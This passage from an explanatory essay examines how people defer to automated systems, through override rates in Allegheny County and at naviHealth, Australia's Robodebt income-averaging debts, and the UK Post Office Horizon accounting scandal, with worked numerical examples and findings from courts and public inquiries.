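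The consequences of refusing to follow the algorithm also differed. A hotline worker who wanted to override a mandatory label had to persuade a supervisor, who could consider the reasons. A case manager who won an extra week for a patient added seven days to a total, however good her reasons were. STAT's sources said they could lose their jobs over that total, while De-Arteaga and colleagues mention no comparable penalty in Allegheny.

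The two employers also had different interests. The county investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it had no capacity for more. It needed workers to turn down some cases, even risky-looking ones. NaviHealth's clients saved money whenever a patient left earlier.

These explanations are tentative. The Allegheny evidence comes from nearly 12,000 reports to the hotline, while the naviHealth evidence comes from documents and a few former employees, who may have been unusually unhappy with the company. The two groups of employees also did different tasks. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary any of the working conditions, so they can't say which mattered most. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar employees using the same tool with and without a target.

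### What an override rate can show

Override rates alone do not show whether employees thought for themselves. The Polish clerks could have considered each profile and still changed under 1% of them, and the hotline workers could have overridden 34% of mandatory labels without thinking for themselves. Suppose three offices each receive 1,000 outputs and change 10 of them.

| What happens in the office | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs that staff notice | Outputs that staff change |
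|---|---|---|---|
| Staff agree with a good system | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Staff trust a poor system | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Staff fear the cost of a change | 100 | 100 | 10 |

An override rate of 1% can have three explanations. The system may be good, in which case nothing needs fixing. Staff may trust a poor system, in which case training or a warning beside doubtful outputs might help. Or staff may know about the errors but fear the consequences of changing an output, and their employer would have to reduce those consequences.

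A high rejection rate can be just as misleading as a low one. Hotline workers in Allegheny rejected about 34% of the mandatory labels, but they could have reached the same rate by rejecting labels at random. The evidence of their good judgment is that they rejected wrong labels more often than correct ones.

Telling whether a system is good or its staff are missing errors requires checking how many of its outputs are wrong. One way is to have independent experts review a random sample. The US health department's inspector general did this with requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019. According to the Senate subcommittee, the review found that insurers should have approved 13% of the denied requests for advance authorisation. Appeals are a poorer guide, because patients who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't.

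An expert review would not show whether staff deferred out of trust or fear, because both offices leave 90 errors in place. To find out, an employer could have staff record their own judgment before they see the output, or an outside researcher could question them anonymously. naviHealth may already have some of this information. In internal messages that STAT reviewed, employees wrote that they had clearly marked certain patients as not ready to leave. But such records will miss any disagreement that staff were afraid to write down.

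Another approach is to see whether employees' decisions change when it becomes harder or easier for them to depart from the algorithm's output. If naviHealth's case managers asked for fewer extensions after the target fell from 3% to 1%, although their patients were no healthier, pressure would be a likely explanation. The evidence that the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce may allow a similar comparison, because the documents on evaluation, pay and discipline go back to November 2017 and the company says it began using nH Predict in July 2019.

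Such comparisons may underestimate the effect of pressure that has lasted for years. Like the clerk in the invented example, people have little reason to look for errors they would be penalized for correcting. Staff who once noticed all 100 errors may come to notice only 10, and if their employer then drops the penalty, the override rate may stay at 1%. New employees may never have learned to do the work without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise this possibility about Allegheny, where every worker they studied had been trained to judge calls without a score.

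## Robodebt: welfare debts calculated by averaging

The hotline workers in Allegheny County could correct a wrong score before it affected a family. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sought to recover welfare debts from 2015 to 2019, took most of the workers who could make such corrections out of the process, so people who received a wrong demand had to correct it themselves.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later examined how the scheme began and why it lasted so long. In the inquiry's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes calls Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

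### A year's pay in equal parts

The Department of Human Services paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink. Recipients reported their earnings each fortnight to Centrelink, which reduced their benefit if they earned more than a certain amount. By law, the benefit depended on what a person actually earned in that fortnight, so that people got help when they had little or no income. Employers told the tax office how much they had paid each worker and over what period, but they could give the period as the whole financial year.

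Robodebt compared the two sets of figures. If they differed and the recipient did not explain why, the program spread the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given. Where this average was higher than the income the recipient had declared, the program treated the difference as undeclared earnings and calculated a debt.

In an invented example, a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the financial year, then loses her job. She claims benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, earns nothing, and truthfully declares nothing. Her employer reports $26,000 for the whole year. Averaging gives

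$26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. The program then finds that Centrelink overpaid her every fortnight by

($1,000 − $100) × 0.50 = $450

Over 13 fortnights, that adds up to a debt of $5,850, though she owes nothing. A 10% penalty, which the department added to many debts, would raise it to $6,435. If her employer had reported the exact dates of her job, the program would have assigned $2,000 to each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing to the rest, and she would have had no debt.

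Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, points out in Austaxpolicy that it is unlikely to work for people without standard full-time hours. He singles out students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Averaging can also favour the recipient. Suppose a man receives benefit all year and earns an undeclared $2,600 in a single fortnight. Averaged over the year, that is $100 a fortnight, so the simplified rule produces no debt. Glenn (2017), then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, found in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* that averaging had helped some of the people who complained to his office and overstated the debts of others.

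### From the letter to the debt collector

The department notified recipients of the problem by letter or through a message in their online government account, but some may never have seen the notice. The department used the address it had on file, although the income in question could be five years old and many people had since moved or stopped using the account. A recipient named Michael told a Senate inquiry that the message in his inbox was marked "general", with nothing to suggest that he needed to reply. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department.

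The department launched the online system in July 2016 and fully rolled it out that September. The first letters did not include a telephone number for the department's compliance division. The Royal Commission found that this was deliberate. The employees who set up the system had drawn on "behavioural insights" and left the number out to force people to respond online, because the expected savings depended on keeping staff involvement low. The department had revised its letters by the time Glenn reported in April 2017. Before the revision, people called Centrelink's general lines, where they often waited a long time and reached staff who did not know enough about the system to help. The department also told its compliance officers to direct people back online.

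The online portal displayed the employer's figure for the recipient to confirm or update. The woman in the example might well have confirmed it, since she did earn $26,000 that year. The portal gave no warning that the program would then spread the money over the months when she had no job. Nobody had tested the portal's screens on recipients. The portal sometimes went down, and people had trouble uploading documents. The program also made mistakes before averaging, such as counting the same job twice because the employer's name appeared in two forms.

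To dispute the figure, the woman would have needed old payslips, or perhaps bank statements, to show when she earned the money. But the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or refused to help, and some recipients did not want to approach a former boss they had fallen out with or reveal that they had been on benefits.

The program averaged a recipient's income and created a debt if she confirmed the annual figure, left gaps in her answers, or did not reply. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

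The department then collected the money by deducting it from current recipients' benefits and requiring former recipients to agree to a repayment plan. If former recipients didn't respond, it could send debt collectors or take their tax refunds. Some people first learned of their supposed debt when a debt collector contacted them.

### Who had to prove what

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Glenn reports that the comparison found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and that staff investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. A compliance officer checked the recipient's file and contacted her. If that did not settle the matter, the officer could require her employer to provide more precise payment records. The department decided whether she owed anything only after these checks.

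Under the old process, a discrepancy was like the flag in the example of the clerk with 100 outputs, because it told staff where to look. Robodebt turned it into proof of a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. The department kept its legal power to request records from employers but stopped using it, and left that task to recipients, who had no such power. (British courts put postmasters in a similar position by presuming that computers worked properly.)

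Passing the work to recipients allowed the department to plan about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, roughly 39 times the previous 20,000 a year. The Royal Commission thinks the earlier investigations had probably already recovered most of the money that people owed. If so, the remaining cases would have included more false alarms and more small debts, and needed more careful checking before the department demanded any money.

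Removing staff was only part of the problem, because an employee who divides $26,000 by 26 gets the same false result as a computer. From July 2015, before the online system was ready, staff applied the new approach by hand to about 100,000 discrepancies. The old process had protected people because staff asked them what they had earned and when, so putting staff back in charge of the averaging would not have restored that protection.

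Most recipients could have done the calculation on a phone, so neither opaque software nor an impression of advanced technology can explain why they complied. They couldn't see the calculation because the department left it out of the notice. A recipient who worked it out anyway still needed evidence of her actual earnings to get the debt removed.

### Belief and payment

In the judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) states that the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 of them, or 88%, which might look like widespread agreement that the debts were real.

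Some people probably did believe they owed the money. It was hard to declare earnings correctly if a job had irregular hours or the employer's pay periods did not match Centrelink's fortnights. A recipient could reasonably suspect that she had made a mistake years ago, especially when a government department said so, and some people had in fact been overpaid. But the inquiry's overview contains no estimate of how many people believed the debts. Confirming annual income on the portal isn't evidence of belief, because people agreed to a correct figure for the year before they knew that it would lead to a debt.

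There is better evidence that other people paid without being persuaded. The Royal Commission concluded that some people "undoubtedly" paid money they did not owe because they were not in a position, practically or psychologically, to show otherwise. It did not estimate their number either. A Senate committee report, excerpted on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2022), quotes a recipient who was told by staff that her circumstances had changed. She knew they had not, and asked, "How do you fight that?" It is unclear from the passage whether she paid.

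A small false debt may not be worth fighting. Suppose a man who receives a demand for $400 expects to spend 20 hours finding payslips and waiting on the phone, and thinks he has a 60% chance of success. Contesting the debt would save him

0.60 × $400 = $240

on average, or $12 for each hour of work. He might pay even if he is certain that the debt is false. For a debt of $5,850, the same effort would save him about $175 an hour, so the time involved is a poor explanation for paying it. The average claim was about $4,100, which suggests that many people who gave in had other reasons, such as missing records, distress or fear. In December 2016, the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, had warned debtors on national television that "you may end up in prison", as the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) recalls.

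Many people made no decision to pay. According to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025), a document for members of the class action, some people paid, others had somebody pay for them, and the government recovered money from others through debt collectors, tax refunds or other means. Beach adds deductions from benefits and money taken from bank accounts. A woman whose tax refund went towards a false debt did not defer to the calculation in any psychological sense, but the 381,000 include her as well as the man who believed his debt and the man who gave up looking for payslips.

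### How the department defended averaging

When the media reported many complaints in December 2016 and January 2017, ministers replied that they were recovering taxpayers' money and that the system had not changed. The department's main argument was that recipients had a chance to correct the figures. A lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised in 2017 that officials could rely on averaged income "as a last resort" if a recipient had this chance but did not provide the information. In 2018, officials told the Ombudsman that averaging used the best available evidence.

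This argument has some force, because a benefits agency can't leave every discrepancy open until the recipient chooses to reply. A recipient's silence is some evidence that she has no good answer if she received a clear question and could easily answer it. But many recipients never received the letter, did not understand what it was for, or no longer had the records. The department knew from its own trials that most people would probably not respond. It could also have obtained better evidence by asking the employers.

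The Ombudsman's 2017 report helped the department (DHS). Glenn criticised the letters, the portal and the lack of support, and recommended changes to all of them, but he was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS" at the time. A debt could pass this test without being owed. The false debt of $5,850 would pass, because the program correctly calculated it from an annual total and a recipient's silence.

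Glenn also rejected critics' claim that the scheme had an error rate of about 20%, which was the share of cases where the department raised no debt after contact with the recipient. He pointed out that the share was similar under the old manual process. The comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because it doesn't measure how many debts were wrong among people who never replied, and the old process did not raise a debt because someone failed to reply.

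### Advice that officials withheld

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging. When the Ombudsman later asked for earlier legal advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion and falsely claimed that the scheme had since changed to let recipients correct their income. The original plan had already included this.

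The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading officials at the Department of Social Services while they prepared the 2015 proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four. The commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities. It did not refer either case to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

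Recipients who questioned the scheme in public faced a department that cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that it was acting lawfully, although it knew of serious legal doubts. Better information about averaging would have helped them only if it had included the advice that officials withheld.

### Appeals that changed one debt at a time

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. Several of its members set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove what a person had earned. The department complied in those cases but kept averaging other recipients' incomes. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level of review, so other recipients were unlikely to know that anyone had won with the same argument.

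The appeals gave a few people what Hirschman calls voice, but recipients had no exit, because they remained liable for an alleged debt after they left the benefit system. To appeal, people had to work out what the department had done from documents that revealed little about it, and they needed the confidence to dispute it.

In August 2018, outside solicitors advised in a draft opinion that the law did not permit averaging. The department that commissioned the opinion never had it finalised and did not act on it. Two recipients then took their cases to the Federal Court. In the first case, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging could not establish the recipient's debt. The Department of Human Services could have defended averaging and obtained a ruling, but it used other evidence to recalculate her debt as zero, hoping this would end the case.

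In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's income was steady throughout the period. The government settled the second case, and the court declared that the averaged data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone.

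About four in five of the reviews came after the first wave of complaints, when the problems were already public. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet counts 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 from then on. If the department running the scheme had applied the tribunal's reasoning to similar cases when it lost, instead of correcting one debt at a time, it could have spared many of the people reviewed later.

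### Compensation in 2026

In 2020, the government promised to refund the money and cancel the unpaid debts. It repaid about $746 million. Recipients had brought a class action, and a first settlement paid them about $112 million in 2022. After the Royal Commission revealed new evidence, their lawyers sought more. On 23 June 2026, Beach approved a further $475 million, bringing total compensation to $587 million on top of the refunds. The government had originally expected the measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

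The new settlement includes a claim for misfeasance in public office, the deliberate or reckless misuse of official power. It also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because of the death of someone in the class action. Beach notes many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt claim. Refunds could not repair that harm, and an appeal would have had to succeed much earlier to prevent it.

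About 125,000 people have registered, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The lead claimant, Katherine Prygodicz, had twice faced a demand for more than $14,000. If everyone who registered qualifies, they will receive an average of about $3,500 after the lawsuit's funder takes its $35 million, though individual amounts will differ. Payments are expected to begin by the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. The government also plans to stop the compensation from counting as income so that it doesn't reduce the benefits of people who still receive them.

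### Rules for automated decisions

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said that people should have a clear way to seek review, and that departments should explain in plain language on their websites how they use automation and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. The commission also recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

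The government accepted both recommendations in November 2023 and committed to developing the framework. A year later, the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed both as "ongoing". In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission noted that the government had implemented recommendations about the budget process and about how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Those changes should make it harder for officials to hide legal doubts, but they do not give a recipient a new way to challenge a calculation.

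Published rules would probably have exposed Robodebt early. A welfare lawyer without technical training could have read that the program divided annual pay by the number of fortnights and seen that this conflicted with the law. A clear route to review would have helped individuals, but tribunal members were already ruling against averaging while the department continued to use it. The Royal Commission therefore also called for important first-level social security decisions to be published, and for systems to bring them to senior officials' attention.

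The inquiry also recommended that Services Australia, the department's successor, stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows recovery to continue, and that recipients have ample opportunity to challenge a debt before the agency sends it to collectors. The woman with the false debt of $5,850 would still have to find her payslips, but she could look for them without losing part of her benefit every fortnight. The government accepted this recommendation too, and its November 2024 update listed it as "ongoing".

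## Horizon: postmasters and the accounts they had to accept

Postmasters in the United Kingdom faced demands based on figures they could not reproduce, from a computer system called Horizon. It was much more complicated than the averaging in Robodebt, which a recipient could have redone on her phone if the department had shown it to her. The Post Office is a state-owned company that contracts with postmasters to run most of its more than 11,000 branches, often inside their own shops. It began installing Horizon in 1999, and by early 2002 every branch had to use it as a till and accounting system. The IT company Fujitsu took over the firm that had built Horizon and ran the system for the Post Office.

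When Horizon showed that a branch was short of money, the Post Office held the postmaster responsible. About 550 people, nearly all of them current or former postmasters, eventually sued in the High Court. Fraser's *Judgment (No.3) "Common Issues"* (2019), from March, deals with what the contracts required of postmasters, and his *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), from December, deals with the software. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry chaired by Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025.

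### How Horizon balanced a branch

Horizon recorded what customers paid in at the counter, what the branch paid out, and deliveries of cash and stock. At the end of each trading period, which lasted four or five weeks, it calculated how much cash the branch should contain:

expected cash = opening cash + cash in − cash out

The postmaster then counted the cash. Any difference between her count and the expected figure was a discrepancy.

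In an invented example, a branch opens the period with £10,000, takes in £60,000 and pays out £58,000. The expected figure is £12,000, but the postmaster counts only £11,000. She may have given a customer too much money, an assistant may have stolen some, or Horizon may have recorded £1,000 that never came in. The screen shows a £1,000 shortfall in all three cases.

In 2005, the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk reported a bug that could produce a false shortfall. In the first version of Horizon, each terminal stored the branch's transactions, and software called Riposte copied them between terminals. A fault in Riposte caused the bug, which affected cash transfers between tills. Suppose a postmaster moves £1,000 to a second till and records its arrival. If that entry does not reach another terminal, an assistant there may still see the money as waiting and record its arrival again. The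 expected total is then £1,000 too high, although no cash is missing.

The bug had probably been in Horizon since 2000. In February 2006, Anne Chambers, a support specialist at Fujitsu, wrote that the problem had "been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". As far as Fraser could tell, nobody had told any postmasters about it. Both sides' expert witnesses agreed there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts.

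### Make good or settle centrally

In its manual, the Post Office told postmasters to "make good" any discrepancy at the end of the trading period. On screen, a postmaster with a shortfall could choose to pay by cash or cheque, or to "settle centrally". She could also ring a helpline.

| What the postmaster did | What happened to the shortfall |
|---|---|
| Chose "make good" | She paid it with her own money |
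| Chose "settle centrally" | The Post Office recorded it as a debt that she had not yet paid |
| Rang the helpline | It stayed in the account |

*Replacing the term 'Settle Centrally'* (Okafor, 2021), an internal Post Office presentation, reproduces the help pages for the later version of Horizon. According to these pages, a postmaster had to clear a discrepancy before the system would let her start the next trading period. At one time she could settle centrally only if the amount was at least £150, so she had to make good smaller shortfalls immediately.

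Fraser found that the Post Office used "settle centrally" to mean a debt that the postmaster could not, or did not wish to, pay immediately, although the phrase might suggest that head office would sort the matter out. He also found that disputed amounts were not removed from the branch's account, contrary to what the Post Office's lawyers had told him. One of the Post Office's own witnesses accepted that the company had still treated these amounts as debts.

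Postmasters had to complete an account called the Branch Trading Statement for each period, and Horizon gave them no way to mark a figure as disputed. Calling the helpline did not change the statement, which looked the same whether a postmaster agreed with every figure or had spent weeks disputing one. One claimant, Mrs Stubbs, called many times about a shortfall before an operator asked whether she wanted to report it as "a dispute", which she thought she had been doing all along.

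A completed statement was therefore poor evidence that a postmaster believed it. Paying could also hide the fault. If the woman in the example puts £1,000 of her own money into the till, the branch holds £12,000 and the account balances. Anyone who looks at the records later will think she repaid money she owed.

### What postmasters could not see

A postmaster could count her cash again and question her assistants. But to trace a software fault, she needed to know when the account had gone wrong and in which transaction, and Horizon did not give her enough information to find out. She would probably not discover a discrepancy until the end of the trading period, when the cause might be a month old. The Post Office still argued that postmasters should identify the time or the product involved so that it could investigate. Fraser called this a more refined way of asking them to do the impossible.

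Alan Bates, after whom the court case is named, had worked with IT systems before he became a postmaster. When he tried to trace his first unexplained shortfall in 2000, he realised that no branch had the data he needed. The Post Office eventually wrote the amount off, but this left the cause unexplained, and any fault could recur.

Horizon's second version, introduced in 2010, stored transactions centrally instead of in the branches. This removed Riposte but introduced a new problem, because what a postmaster saw on her screen could now differ from the central record. One bug caused exactly this, in a few steps:

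1. A postmaster with a discrepancy printed a trial balance and began moving to the next trading period.
2. Horizon offered to transfer the discrepancy to a holding account, and she cancelled.
3. If she then moved to the next period in the same session, the discrepancy disappeared from her screen but remained in the central record.

No message warned the postmaster of the mismatch. The Post Office called the sequence of events that triggered the bug unusual, but Fraser thought it quite natural for someone with a discrepancy to press "cancel". The bug affected about 60 branches, mostly between August and October 2010. One postmaster reported a discrepancy of £109 but could not have reported the bug, having no way of knowing it existed. Fujitsu fixed the software that October. The Post Office corrected the affected accounts, and in one case Fujitsu itself inserted the correction into a branch's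 accounts, so a branch's records could change without anyone there entering anything.

Unlike the patient with the mistranslated hospital instructions, a postmaster knew from her cash count that something was wrong. She also had reason to think that other postmasters might have the same problem. Several claimants recalled asking the Post Office for help, and the claimants alleged that it had told them they were the only ones with such difficulties. If so, the Post Office deprived them of one of the few ways they had to judge whether Horizon was reliable.

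### The price of refusing to pay

Some shortfalls began at a few hundred pounds and grew to tens of thousands within months. Some postmasters paid with their own money, though they did not accept that they had done anything wrong. The Post Office conceded that its older contract made postmasters liable only for losses caused by negligence or fault, but in its letters it demanded payment as though they were liable for every loss.

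A postmaster who refused to accept Horizon's accounts could lose her business. The Post Office suspended Mrs Stubbs and locked her out of the branch where she had worked for 27 years, first as her husband's assistant. It ended Bates's contract while he was challenging Horizon's accuracy, and he believes it did so because of that challenge. For many postmasters, buying or leasing a shop was the largest investment they would ever make, and some lived on the premises. Even a postmaster who was certain that a £500 shortfall was false might pay it to protect all this.

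After suspending a postmaster, the Post Office held an interview to decide whether to end the contract. It did not allow lawyers to attend, and in the cases Fraser examined, it did not tell the postmasters exactly what they had to answer. One of them, Mr Abdulla, tried to explain that his problems involved corrections to his lottery accounts, but the interviewer did not believe him. Documents at the trial showed that he had told the truth about the corrections. Neither he nor the interviewer had those documents at the time.

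### From "settle centrally" to "Review or Dispute"

In the High Court, the Post Office relied on an old rule about agents who handle other people's money. If an agent gives her employer an account and both treat it as settled, the account binds her unless she proves a mistake. The Post Office argued that a postmaster who had completed a Branch Trading Statement therefore had to prove it was wrong, and that if she had knowingly submitted a false account, the court should presume the facts against her.

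Fraser rejected both arguments for any period in which a postmaster had contacted the helpline about a shortfall. He held that she had not agreed the account and had submitted it only because her contract required her to. She did not need to have used a particular phrase when she called. The ruling gave less help to a postmaster who had paid without contacting the helpline, even if she had doubted the figure just as strongly, because she had no call to cite as evidence.

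On 13 May 2021, the Post Office replaced "settle centrally" with a button labelled "Review or Dispute". According to the old help page, a postmaster who settled centrally accepted the loss unless she followed a separate dispute process. Under the new definition, the amount goes into a central holding account pending payment, correction, dispute or further investigation. The postmaster should ring a support centre to say what she wants, and the Post Office will contact her if she doesn't ring. The Post Office does not try to recover the money during an investigation.

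This is an improvement, because choosing the button no longer means accepting the debt. But Okafor describes it as a short-term measure with "no change to process". The button covers everything from a planned payment to a flat denial, so a postmaster still has to explain her objection by phone. The Post Office also still investigates its own claim. The Post Office's *Improving our systems and processes* says that the company now informs postmasters of known Horizon errors through an online portal. That could help them more than the new label, since a postmaster who knows about a bug has a reason to dispute a particular figure. The company does not say there how often postmasters win their disputes.

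Postmasters may still need such a process. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry began by assuming that the current version of Horizon, in use since 2017, was far more reliable than its predecessors. After hearing from Fujitsu and postmasters, it warned that this assumption might not be wholly justified.

### Belief and pretence at the Post Office

Some trust in Horizon was reasonable if most branches balanced most of the time. But a system can be right in nearly every case and still be wrong about many of the shortfalls it reports. If 11,000 branches each complete 12 statements a year, they produce 132,000. Suppose that one statement in 1,000 shows a false shortfall, and that two in 1,000 show a real loss for which the postmaster is to blame. The share of shortfalls that are false is then

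132 ÷ (132 + 264) ≈ 33%

These rates are invented, but they show the flaw in defending a particular figure by citing the software's general reliability, as the Post Office did when it maintained that Horizon was "robust" and therefore extremely unlikely to have caused a shortfall. In this example, Horizon produces a false shortfall in only 0.1% of statements, yet an investigator who always blamed the postmaster for a shortfall would be wrong a third of the time.

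An investigator who reasoned this way might sincerely believe the data, but the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that sincere belief could not explain the behaviour of everyone at the Post Office. Some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that had not happened. A number of senior and more junior Post Office employees also knew, or should have known, this about the first version. Yet the Post Office maintained what the inquiry calls "the fiction that its data was always accurate". The inquiry left its explanation of the evidence for these findings to a later volume.

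An interviewer who trusted Horizon because nobody had told her about its bugs was deferring to it, and a list of known bugs might have changed her mind. A manager who knew about the bugs but insisted that the data were right was making other people defer to the software without deferring to it himself. A postmaster on the phone could not tell which kind of employee she was dealing with, and had to pay either way.

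The Post Office also had a strong interest in believing the figures. It told the High Court that if the postmasters were broadly right, its way of doing business would face an "existential threat". It had no comparable reason to look for errors in its favour, because postmasters covered the shortfalls.

### Horizon in court

Lee Castleton, a postmaster in Bridlington, was among the first to argue in court that a shortfall was not real. The Post Office sued him for about £25,800 after an audit in 2004. He had rung the helpdesk several times about his accounts. At the trial, he represented himself. The judge accepted that a few other postmasters had complained about Horizon, but refused to hear the facts behind their complaints because that would mean "a trial within a trial". The judge also heard evidence from Anne Chambers of Fujitsu, who had written the email about the Callendar Square bug.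 He ruled for the Post Office in 2007.

Castleton's case shows how hard it was for one postmaster to prove a pattern that would have been visible across many branches, though it does not show that the Callendar Square bug caused his shortfall. The Post Office later cited its victory as authority for the claim that postmasters had to prove their accounts wrong. Fraser disagreed, because Castleton had admitted the account and nobody had fully argued who bore the burden of proof.

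Between 2000 and the autumn of 2013, the Post Office itself prosecuted other postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales, using Horizon data as evidence that money was missing. Prosecuting authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland brought similar cases. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concludes that courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people of offences such as theft, fraud and false accounting. It estimates that about 7.5% of defendants were acquitted.

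### The presumption that computers work

In these prosecutions in England and Wales, the Post Office benefited from a legal presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change the rule, summarises it as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

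The law had once taken the opposite position. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could accept a statement in a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact only if someone showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. They also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking the statement was inaccurate because of improper use of the computer.

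In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. Parliament did so in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. From 2000, courts applied the presumption instead, as Horizon was spreading through the branches.

In theory, a defendant only had to show that Horizon might not have been working correctly, rather than that it had caused her shortfall. The prosecution would then have to prove that it had been working correctly. But even this required evidence, and most of the useful evidence was at Fujitsu, whose staff kept logs of faults and of the branches that reported them. The woman with the missing £1,000 had a cash count and a figure on a screen. She might never have heard of Riposte, in which case she could not have asked for the records about it.

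The discrepancy did not help her, because the prosecution offered it as evidence of theft. She also could not easily point to other postmasters if the Post Office had told her that she was the only one. The presumption put much the same burden on her as Robodebt put on people who had to disprove a debt, but she could go to prison if she failed.

Section 69 might not have protected her either. Someone from the Post Office or Fujitsu could have testified that Horizon was operating properly, and a court that heard no other evidence might have believed it. Any rule about the burden of proof will work badly if the people who hold the records conceal them or do not look at them.

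### The case for keeping a presumption

Prosecutors use computer evidence in many cases, including driving offences and fraud trials with thousands of digital documents. If they had to prove that every device had worked correctly, defendants could delay a trial by questioning machines that nobody seriously doubted. The UK government warned when it announced the call for evidence in January 2025 that such a requirement could affect how quickly courts complete cases. *'Hard Cases Make Bad Laws'*, a law firm's article, describes the possible reform as one of the biggest changes to prosecutors' obligations in a generation.

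This is a good argument against bringing section 69 back for all computer evidence, but a weak one for presuming that a system like Horizon works. The government's own proposed reform would cover evidence that software generates, such as output from Horizon, fraud detection programs and automated hospital reports. It would exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

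The boundary is less clear than the list implies, because a breathalyser also calculates its result from a sensor's signal. A better reason to exclude the breathalyser is that a technician can test it with a sample of known strength. Nobody could have tested Horizon's figure for a particular branch this way, because there was no independent record of what the branch should have contained. A court could more reasonably presume that a device works correctly if experts can easily test it.

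Requiring disclosure might cost less than requiring proof. A respondent quoted by Computer Weekly, the trade publication that first reported the scandal in 2009, asked that systems like Horizon be reviewed regularly and that their technical standards and performance be disclosed. The respondent also wanted the government to consider similar safeguards in civil cases. For Horizon, this could have meant giving each defendant the list of known bugs. The Post Office could have obtained that list from its supplier far more cheaply than a defendant could have reconstructed it.

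Other critics think both the old rule and the new one are out of date. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption was always questionable because the Law Commission had reached incorrect conclusions. Probable Futures, an academic research project, points out that criminal justice now uses AI systems whose outputs are probabilities. Such a system can work as designed and still identify the wrong suspect, so knowing that the computer was "operating properly" would not settle whether to believe it.

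The call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025. In September 2026, according to the UK government's page, a summary of the responses was still to be published "in due course", and the page gave no decision on reform. Even a good reform of criminal evidence would not have helped the many postmasters who paid under their contracts without going to court. They needed a way to contest Horizon's figure before it became a debt.

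### Convictions and compensation in late 2026

In May 2024 the government brought in legislation to overturn about 900 Horizon convictions, after the courts had overturned more than 100 on appeal, according to Flinders in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* (2026). The legislation meant that those convicted no longer had to prove, case by case, that Horizon had been at fault.

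It did not help those whom the Post Office prosecuted over shortfalls in Capture, an accounting program that some branches used in the 1990s. Investigators concluded in 2024 that there was a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture had also caused shortfalls. By February 2026, no court had overturned a Capture conviction, and the government still expected these postmasters to appeal individually. One member of the House of Lords objected that they could hardly be expected to have kept documents for over 25 years.

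The Department for Work and Pensions also prosecuted about 100 postmasters for benefit fraud, with support from the Post Office. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that reviews of these cases were still delayed.

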